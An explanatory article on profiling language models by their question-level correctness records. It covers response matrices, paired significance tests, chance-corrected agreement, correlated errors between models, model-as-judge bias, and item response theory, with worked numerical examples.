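# Profiling language models by which questions they answer correctly

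## What is a correctness record, and what does a benchmark score leave out?

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The result people usually quote is the share of questions a model got right. To calculate that share, the testing software first marks each question 1 if the model passed or 0 if it failed. This list of 1s and 0s is the model's correctness record. Its average is the aggregate score, which is usually all that developers publish.

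Researchers in education and psychology have analysed exams question by question for decades. Similar work on language models is newer and patchier. Researchers hope that a model's correctness record contains useful information that its benchmark score leaves out, and that some of this information remains when they reduce the record to a profile. A profile is any short description of the model computed from its record.

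### MMLU and its headline figure

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The test uses 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 in each subject. The rest are used as worked examples and for tuning.

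In the standard setup, the software shows the model up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so the software takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer. If that letter matches the answer key, the software records a 1, whether the model gave the letter a probability of 95% or 30%.

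Write $Y_{ij}$ for the result of model $i$ on question $j$, and the aggregate score on $M$ questions is just

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} Y_{ij}.$$

In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU benchmark. Its results by subject ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which is about what random guessing would get on four-option questions. The overall score was therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-3 answered chemistry questions.

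The same record can produce two slightly different "MMLU scores", depending on how the results are averaged. The formula above counts every question equally, but the company Hugging Face averaged the 57 subject scores instead in its *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*. An average MMLU subject has about 247 questions and the smallest have 100, so a question in one of the smallest subjects carries roughly two and a half times as much weight under the second method as under the first.

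### A small response matrix

A response matrix combines the correctness records of several models, with one row per model and one column per question. It is the basic object in *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI from Stanford AIMS Lab. The invented example below has four models and eight questions, the first four on chemistry and the last four on law.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Score |
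|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 87.5% |
| Birch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cedar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Elm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Pass rate | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

Birch and Cedar tie at 50%. Now read across their rows: they agree on only two questions, Q1, which every model passes, and Q4, which every model fails. On the other six, whenever one is right the other is wrong. Elm has a lower score than Birch but matches it on seven questions out of eight. So of the three other models, the one with Birch's exact score is the one that least resembles it. (Real models disagree on some questions by luck alone, so a serious comparison has to correct for chance.)

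The average of each column is that question's pass rate, which shows how hard these four models found it. Q1 and Q4 don't help tell the models apart. Q4 might be extremely hard, or its answer key might be wrong, and the table doesn't show which. Q3, Q7 and Q8 have identical columns, so together they distinguish these models no better than any one of them would alone.

### One score, scores by subject, passes by question

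A table of scores by subject is more detailed than a single score, but it is still a set of averages, even though people often treat it as detailed data on what a model can do. In the toy example, eight questions allow 256 different correctness records, and 70 of them give a score of four out of eight. Adding the subject scores, two out of four in chemistry and two out of four in law, narrows the 70 to 36. Birch and Cedar are both among those 36, so they tie overall and in both subjects, and only the question-by-question record separates them.

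On a real benchmark, subject scores are more informative than that, as GPT-3's chemistry result shows. But they still depend on how someone chose to group the questions. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Finding that gap requires the result for each face and a label for skin type, because separate scores for men and women would not show differences by skin type.

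A benchmark score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, averages across them, so understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning. A reader who disagrees with this weighting can recompute the average from the separate results, but not from the final score alone.

### What the records are for

The most obvious use of a correctness record is to describe a model in more detail than a score does. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer screening system that did better overall than six human radiologists, yet missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital would want to know about those misses when deciding whether to use the system alongside its radiologists or instead of them.

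A list of 14,079 ones and zeros is too long to make sense of by reading, so a profile summarizes it. *EmbedLLM* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected the records of 112 models on 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks and trained a network to compress each record into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar models get similar lists. One aim was routing, which means picking the model most likely to answer an incoming question correctly.

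The other use is to judge a new model from only a few questions. Suppose there is only time to ask a fifth model, Fir, Q3 and Q6, and it fails both. From those two answers alone, the best estimate of its score is 0%. But in the table, Elm is the only model that failed both questions. If Fir behaves like Elm, it will pass Q1, Q2 and Q5, fail the rest and score 37.5%. This prediction is possible because the other models have already answered all eight questions. In this kind of work, the models with known records are called source models, and the new model is called the target model.

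The example is contrived so that Q3 and Q6 give a different pair of results for each of the four source models, and Fir may not behave like any of them. The method depends on new models failing in roughly the ways old models failed, which can only be tested with large response matrices from real models.

### Where real records come from

For models with downloadable weights, the biggest source of question-level results is Hugging Face, which hosts such models. Its staff found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce, so they set up the Open LLM Leaderboard to test every model in an identical setup, with the same questions in the same order. They also released a "details" file of inputs and outputs for each model. The first version used six benchmarks, including MMLU, and closed in June 2024. Its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds 7,059 datasets. A second version used harder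 benchmarks and also has a separate file for each model, most with 43,000 to 48,000 rows. Hugging Face has since archived the project, after testing more than 11,000 models. Most of the question-level files date from February and March 2025, so the collection is huge but doesn't cover the models of 2026.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a set of benchmarks from Stanford, also covers closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Burnell and colleagues single it out as a rare project that releases its results question by question. Other researchers have turned those results into response matrices, including two from Stanford AIMS Lab. *Fantastic Bugs* uses a matrix of 180 models and 21,905 questions to find faulty questions. *ReEval*'s matrix is larger, with 183 models and 84,327 questions, but only 37% of its cells contain a result.

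Both of these are in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, which has gathered 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million questions from 270 benchmarks. These totals make it look somewhat more complete than it is, since they average about eleven responses per question and many entries cover a single model. The largest entry visible in its catalogue, NaturalReasoning, accounts for more than a million of the questions but has unmarked answers from only one model. The smaller OpenEval collection is better for comparing models because it has more responses per question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the position paper that introduced OpenEval, reports 10.7 million responses from 444 models to 160,000 questions, or about 67 per question.

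Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* matrix is close to ideal in shape, with 49 models and 26,529 graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both score 60.24%, or roughly 15,980 correct answers each. Going by the scores alone, they could have answered exactly the same questions correctly, or one could be right and the other wrong on nearly 80% of the questions.

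Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* matrix includes newer models, up to late 2025, but is much messier. The benchmark has 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The matrix covers 1,792 of them and 19 models, with 39% of the cells filled. It leaves out the question text because the benchmark's owners restrict access to it. The top row is an ensemble, a system that combines the answers of several models. Two rows average exactly zero. One belongs to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, whose close relative DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scores 24%, so the zero probably means that the model answered very few of the questions or that something went wrong in the run.

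Gaps like these are more than a minor nuisance because they don't fall at random. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* chapter lists some common causes: evaluators run expensive models on fewer benchmarks, can't run closed models on tests that need a local copy, and skip tests on which they expect a model to do badly. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, evaluators never ran older models on the later problems, which leaves 11.2% of the matrix empty. If nobody had run Cedar on Q5 and Q6 in the toy table, its average over the remaining six questions would be 67%, well above Birch's, without any change in the model.

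### Why published scores can't fill the gaps

Adding the many results that developers publish themselves would only partly fix this, because they are often aggregate scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and a public repository for evaluation results, which covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. The repository's roughly 200,000 results are aggregate scores. The format allows an optional file of question-level results, but contributors can supply it only if the original source kept those results.

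Every benchmark run produces a full correctness record, but according to the OpenEval paper, evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full. That figure is old and covers AI research in general, but Batzner and colleagues still describe question-level data as rare. Part of the reason is that cleaning, documenting and hosting the files takes work and earns little credit. Burnell and colleagues also report that many researchers fear that sharing the data would help others find flaws in their systems or beat them to the next paper. Some leaderboards, including the Russian-language benchmark MERA, collect question-level submissions but keep them private.

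Readers cannot reconstruct a correctness record from the score alone. A score of 50% on eight questions fits 70 different records, and with 14,079 questions the number of possible records is vastly larger. Two published scores also may not come from the same test. Evaluators have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, because their testing software differed. Readers often cannot detect such a mismatch. In 98% of the rows that Batzner and colleagues collected, the service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown.

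The remaining option is to run the tests again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating only the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They call this estimate conservative because it excludes failed attempts, repeated runs and human marking. If the developer has since withdrawn a closed model, nobody can rerun the tests to recover its record.

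## How different are two models with similar scores?

Suppose two models, A and B, have answered the same 1,000 questions, and A scores 70% while B scores 67%. Their correctness records sort the questions into four groups:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| A fails | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

The example is invented, but its four counts are enough to work out whether A is really better than B and how similar the two models are.

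### Is A really better than B?

Both models would score slightly differently on another 1,000 questions about the same subjects. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one such set of questions to another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives two formulas for the standard error of the gap between two models, and they lead to different conclusions here.

The cruder formula needs only the two scores. A result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and averaging over $n$ questions divides that by $n$. If the two records are unrelated, the variances simply add up:

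$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{1000} + \frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{1000}} \approx 0.021$$

The standard error of the gap is 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the true gap could be anywhere from −1.1 to +7.1 points, and B might be the better model.

The other formula pairs the results question by question. Subtracting B's result from A's gives +1 on 80 questions, −1 on 50 and 0 on the other 870. The average difference is still 0.03. Its variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or 0.130 − 0.0009 = 0.1291, so

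$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1291}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

Now the interval runs from +0.8 to +5.2 points, and A is ahead.

The models haven't changed, so where did the extra precision come from? The two formulas differ by a single term:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B) = 0.2100 + 0.2211 - 2 \times 0.151 = 0.1291$$

The covariance is the share of questions both models pass, 0.62, minus the share they would both pass if their results were independent, 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.469. It is positive because A and B tend to pass the same questions. A harder sample of questions would therefore lower both scores and change the gap little. The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance, so it overstates how much the gap could vary between samples.

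Counting disagreements supports the same conclusion. Unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 432 questions. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, A's lead would typically differ from zero by about √432 ≈ 21 questions, so a lead of 30 would be unremarkable. But A and B disagree on only 130 questions, which reduces the typical difference to about √130 ≈ 11 and makes a lead of 30 hard to attribute to luck. McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models, applies this reasoning using only the questions on which the models disagree. Here it gives (|80 − 50| − 1)² / 130 ≈ 6.5, and luck alone would produce a value at least this large about once in 90 tries.

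Miller calls this extra precision "free" because it needs no new questions, though it does need the records. The gain can be larger than in this example. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could.

Both formulas assume that the questions are drawn independently, which is false when several of them concern the same passage of text. On DROP, a reading benchmark built that way, Miller found that the correct standard error for a single score was three times the one that assumes independence. Comparing many pairs of models also produces false positives. The SuperGPQA matrix from the previous section has 49 models and therefore 1,176 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about 59 pairs would look different even if all the models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model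 Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) handles the many comparisons by fitting one statistical model to all the records.

### Chance-corrected agreement

Two models with similar scores can answer very different sets of questions correctly, so the 3-point gap doesn't show how alike A and B are. The obvious measure of likeness is the share of questions that both pass or both fail, which is 87% here. But accurate models agree on many questions even if they are unrelated. Two unrelated models that each score 90% will agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If each scored 50%, they would agree on only half.

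Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same scores. For A and B, $c_{\text{exp}}$ = 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.568, so $\kappa$ = (0.87 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568) ≈ 0.70. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means their records are identical, and a negative value means they agree less often than expected by chance. In the toy table from the previous section, $\kappa$ is 0.75 for Birch and Elm and −0.5 for Birch and Cedar.

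If A and B had both scored 92%, the same 87% agreement would give a $\kappa$ of only about 0.12. So raw agreement figures from benchmarks of different difficulty aren't comparable.

Unequal scores limit how high the corrected figure can be. A model scoring 90% and one scoring 50% can agree on at most 60% of questions, which caps $\kappa$ at 0.2. $\kappa$ would be that low even if the stronger model passed every question the weaker one passed. A low $\kappa$ between a strong model and a weak one is therefore poor evidence that they fail in different ways.

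### Which wrong answer did they give?

A correctness record also doesn't distinguish one wrong answer from another. The 250 questions that A and B both got wrong count as agreement, even where the two models chose different options.

Suppose each question has four options. If the models picked at random among the three wrong ones, they would give the same answer on about 83 of the 250 questions they both missed. If they gave the same answer on 150, or 60%, that would suggest they had learned some of the same errors rather than guessed. The 1s and 0s can't show this because they record only whether each answer was correct.

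*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that captures this, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It keeps the formula for $\kappa$ but counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they match. For A and B, observed agreement falls to (620 + 150) / 1000 = 0.77. Chance agreement also falls, to 0.469 + 0.099/3 = 0.502, because unrelated models that are both wrong would match only a third of the time. CAPA is therefore about 0.54. With the same four counts, it could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.74, depending on how many wrong answers matched.

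The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, instead of only its final choice:

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + w\,(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)$$

$D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give the correct option. The weight $w$ is the chance that two random wrong choices match, averaged over the questions, which is one third if every question has four options. CAPA uses probabilities because a model split 49–51 between two options and a model split 51–49 choose opposite answers while barely differing. It gives them an agreement of about 0.50 on that question instead of 0. Oddly, a model compared with an exact copy of itself would also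 get about 0.50 there. The formula measures how often two randomly sampled answers would match, so uncertain models look less alike than confident ones.

### How alike are real models' mistakes?

The 60% in the example is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It compared 71 models from HELM on 14,042 MMLU questions, and 349 models from Hugging Face's second leaderboard on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, and most of its questions have ten options.

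| Data set | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |

On HELM, 97.5% of pairs were above the random rate, as were all pairs on Hugging Face. In a third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated, though such ratings are subjective.

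Shared origins explain some of this agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. One surprising pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

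More worryingly, better models err more alike, even when they come from different companies. On HELM, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average erred alike at a rate about 13 points higher than an average pair. Sharing a developer added only about 2 points. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands, compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band, and also found that similarity rose with accuracy. Models with an unusual architecture called Mamba weren't a clear exception.

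Newer models still differ enough that it matters which ones are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) collected chat responses from 38 models and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, after adjusting for their length and mix of characters. Pairs with more distinct responses tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was negative on all ten but weak, with an average partial correlation of −0.22.

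Models don't answer identically every time, so repeated runs of one model give a baseline for comparing two models. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models of one family, and 0.47 between models of different families. The correlation for A and B is 0.70, so by this standard they are practically the same model.

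### Hard questions, bad questions or shared training?

All of these results depend on what we expect from unrelated models, and that expectation changes when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy, with A passing 95% of them and B 92%, while the other half are hard, with A passing 45% and B 42%. The overall scores are still 70% and 67%, but otherwise unrelated models with those pass rates would agree on 69.3% of the questions, instead of the 56.8% expected from the overall scores alone. For the same set of results, chance-corrected agreement drops from 0.70 to 0.58.

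Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this correction on the HELM and Hugging Face data using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. This is a serious objection to the headline figures. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.

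However, the difficulty estimates come from the same models' failures. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and correcting for difficulty removes the shared failures it was meant to measure. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, and it came back as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to work. The result for the Hugging Face models was clearer, because they fell into two clusters that followed who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at, and difficulty alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

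Difficulty can also be measured without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people, and measured difficulty by how much those people disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the gap between a panel of nine models and nine independent voters. Questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models, so this result rules out only one version of the difficulty explanation.

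A wrong answer key can also produce false overlap, because two models that are both right appear to share an error. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, every model with a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the official answer. The key is an obvious suspect on those questions, but the agreement doesn't prove it wrong, because these models often make the same mistake. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling the answers between questions.

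Errors in the answer key could explain all the agreement beyond chance between A and B only if the key were wrong on 100 of the 1,000 questions and both models answered all 100 correctly. Correcting those errors would bring the 60% down to the random rate of a third. Real keys contain many errors, but usually not that many. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, which have no tempting wrong options to choose from. Their average errors on each question still correlated at 0.64–0.67, using measures that limit the effect of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%.

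When models are close to a perfect score, mistakes in the answer key can account for most of their shared errors. This would happen if A and B each failed only 60 questions, and the key was wrong on 40 that both failed. Wrong keys would also make better models look more alike, since models' real errors disappear as they improve but the wrong keys remain. This can't account for much of the trend on MMLU-Pro, where a model as large as Llama-3.1-70B got only 51% on the questions that Goel and colleagues used for their experiment on judging, but it is a concern for today's best models on older benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts sorted apparent errors into those of the model, the grader and the benchmark. That kind of check seems necessary before drawing strong conclusions from overlapping failures among top models.

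The remaining explanation, shared training data, is plausible because developers draw on much of the same internet, and some train their models on other models' outputs. The family effects and the clusters by builder are consistent with it, but also with shared architectures and training methods. Tieman and Markou offer convergence in training data only as an intuition. Testing this properly would require training otherwise identical models on different data and comparing their mistakes.

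### Using one model to check another

For someone who uses one model to check another, how often the two make the same error matters more than why. An error that both models make because the question is hard is as likely to go unnoticed as one they both learned from the same web page.

If B checks A by flagging every question on which their answers differ, it catches 150 of A's 300 errors. B answers 50 of those questions correctly and gives a different wrong answer on the other 100. It misses the remaining 150 errors because it gives the same wrong answers as A. If A's answers are used as the key for marking B, B scores 77% instead of its true 67%, because it matches A on 620 right answers and 150 wrong ones out of 1,000 questions.

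Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation when they used real models as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without a key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after allowing for accuracy. So removing a judge's own answers from a leaderboard isn't enough to make it fair.

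The usual advice is to pick a checker from a different family. A November 2026 study suggests that this helps less than people hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of shared error into two parts:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. For A and B, the first term is 0.099 and the second is 0.151, which sum to the 25% of questions that both fail. Choosing a checker from a different family can shrink only the second term, and a less accurate checker increases the first.

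Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that judged each claim from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models being from different families. On average, a second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

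Adding more checkers runs into the same problem. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ models is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. A and B together are worth about 1.2 votes. Kohli's nine judges, from seven families, were worth about 2.2, and the best of them did as well as the whole panel or better. Panels aren't always pointless, though. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 votes and still beat every single judge. Tieman and Markou found that five-model panels picked for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, against 12.7 for equally capable panels.

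How far to trust agreement between models also depends on the subject. When the four models in Liu's panel all gave the same answer to a problem from the MATH-500 benchmark, they were right 99.5% of the time. There are many ways to get a math problem wrong, so mistakes rarely coincide. On the graduate science questions of GPQA, the four agreed on only about 26 of 198, and the grader marked six of those shared answers wrong. Two of the six were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four came from habits the models shared. In one case, all four gave an enthalpy per mole when the official answer was per gram.

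## How is a record reduced to a few numbers?

Comparing records two at a time becomes unwieldy when there are many models. A profile instead describes each model separately, using anywhere from one number to several hundred. The aggregate score is already a one-number profile, so a more complex method is worth using only if it extracts more information from the same record.

### A single ability

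The best-known alternative to the score is item response theory (IRT), the method from human exams that Jo and colleagues used to correct for difficulty. The version most common in work on language models has two parameters per question:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The left side is the probability that model $i$ passes question $j$. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

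When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination $a$ sets how quickly the probability changes on either side of that point. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 62% of the time if $a$ is 0.5, 73% if $a$ is 1 and 88% if $a$ is 2.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale themselves. They often set the average ability of the models they are studying to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 0.8 then means 0.8 standard deviations above the average of those models, and the same model would get a lower number if it were studied with stronger models.

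A "pass" can also mean something other than a correct answer. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the formula to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. On most of these benchmarks, a model passes by refusing a harmful request, so "ability" is closer to a tendency to refuse.

### Working out an ability by hand

Suppose a model answers three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1. It passes the first two and fails the third. We can estimate its ability by trying different values of $\theta$ and choosing the one that makes this record most likely. The likelihood of the record is the product of the probabilities of passing the first question, passing the second and failing the third.

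| Ability tried | P(pass easy) | P(pass medium) | P(pass hard) | Likelihood of pass, pass, fail | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.267 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.317 | 1.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.326 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.322 | 2.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.285 | 2.36 |

The likelihood peaks at about 0.8. That is also where the expected number of passes, which is the sum of the three probabilities, equals the two passes the model actually got. This is no coincidence. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives

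$$\sum_j a_j\,\big(Y_j - P_j(\theta)\big) = 0$$

and when every $a_j$ is the same, it cancels out and leaves "actual passes = expected passes".

The only part of the record this equation uses is the total number of passes. A model that failed the easy question and passed the other two would therefore also get an ability of 0.8. That record is about seven times less likely at every value of $\theta$, so its likelihood peaks in the same place. Such an unlikely record may be a sign that something is wrong with the test or the model, but it doesn't change the estimate.

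When all questions have equal discrimination and every model answers the same questions, a model's IRT ability is its score on a stretched scale. It doesn't depend on which questions the model passed.

Even this version is useful when models have answered different questions, which is how IRT can handle the gaps in real response matrices. Passing two of three questions with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 would give a model an ability of 2.8 instead of 0.8, although the score is 67% in both cases.

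Three answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error here is about 1.3, which is larger than the estimate itself. A model that answered all three questions correctly would have no finite estimate, because raising $\theta$ would always make its record more likely.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid infinite abilities by adding a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing any answers about which values are likely. They assume that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the example, this would lower the ability of 0.8 to about 0.3, and a model with three passes would get 0.9. With hundreds of informative questions, the prior makes much less difference.

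### Unequal discriminations

Now suppose the easy, medium and hard questions have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. The $a_j$ no longer cancel, so the estimate depends on a total that weights each pass by the question's discrimination.

| Record (easy, medium, hard) | Score | Weighted total | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, fail | 67% | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| pass, fail, pass | 67% | 2.5 | 1.34 |
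| fail, pass, pass | 67% | 3.0 | 1.91 |

Three models with the same score now have very different abilities, because the estimate depends on which questions each one answered correctly. Oddly, the model that failed the easiest question has the highest ability. That question separates levels of ability so poorly that even a model with an ability of 1.91 would fail it 19% of the time, so failing it is only weak evidence of low ability. The same model passed the hard question, which is strong evidence of high ability because that question separates levels sharply.

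A question's difficulty doesn't affect its weight. If two questions have the same discrimination and a model has answered both, passing the harder one counts no more than passing the easier one.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight. They also tried adding a guessing parameter, which stops the probability of a pass from falling to zero, and a slip parameter, which stops it from reaching one. By one criterion, the guessing parameter improved the fit on one benchmark and the slip parameter on none. By a stricter criterion, neither improved it on any benchmark. The guessing parameter could matter more on a multiple-choice test like MMLU, since these eight benchmarks use free-text responses.

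Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show how the weights affect results on MMLU. They fitted each subject separately, using results for 6,544 models, nearly all from Hugging Face's first leaderboard. In high school government and politics, models with similar averages could have clearly different abilities. A plot of ability against average score showed separate curved bands, and the upper band contained mostly models derived from the open model Mistral. When they weighted the questions by discrimination, the bands nearly merged into a single curve.

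As Takayama and Shimizu point out, the bands merge because the estimation equation ties ability to the weighted average. The merger therefore isn't independent evidence that the weighted average is a more accurate measure of the models.

Most of their data are also probabilities rather than passes and fails. The Hugging Face files include the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the equation works just as well with that number in place of the 1 or 0. But the two kinds of data aren't interchangeable, because a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question passes them all, yet its average probability is only 0.6. For the 22 models with both kinds of data, abilities estimated from passes and fails tended to be higher.

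### Why a hundred or two models aren't enough

The hand calculation took the difficulties and discriminations as given, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from the same response matrix as the abilities. One way is to start with a rough ability for each model, fit a curve to each question using those abilities, use the curves to improve the abilities, and repeat the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

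Benchmarks usually have many questions and few models, whereas human exams often have thousands of test-takers. After cleaning, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 5,067 questions with two parameters each, so they had to estimate over 10,000 question parameters from at most 192 pass-or-fail results per question.

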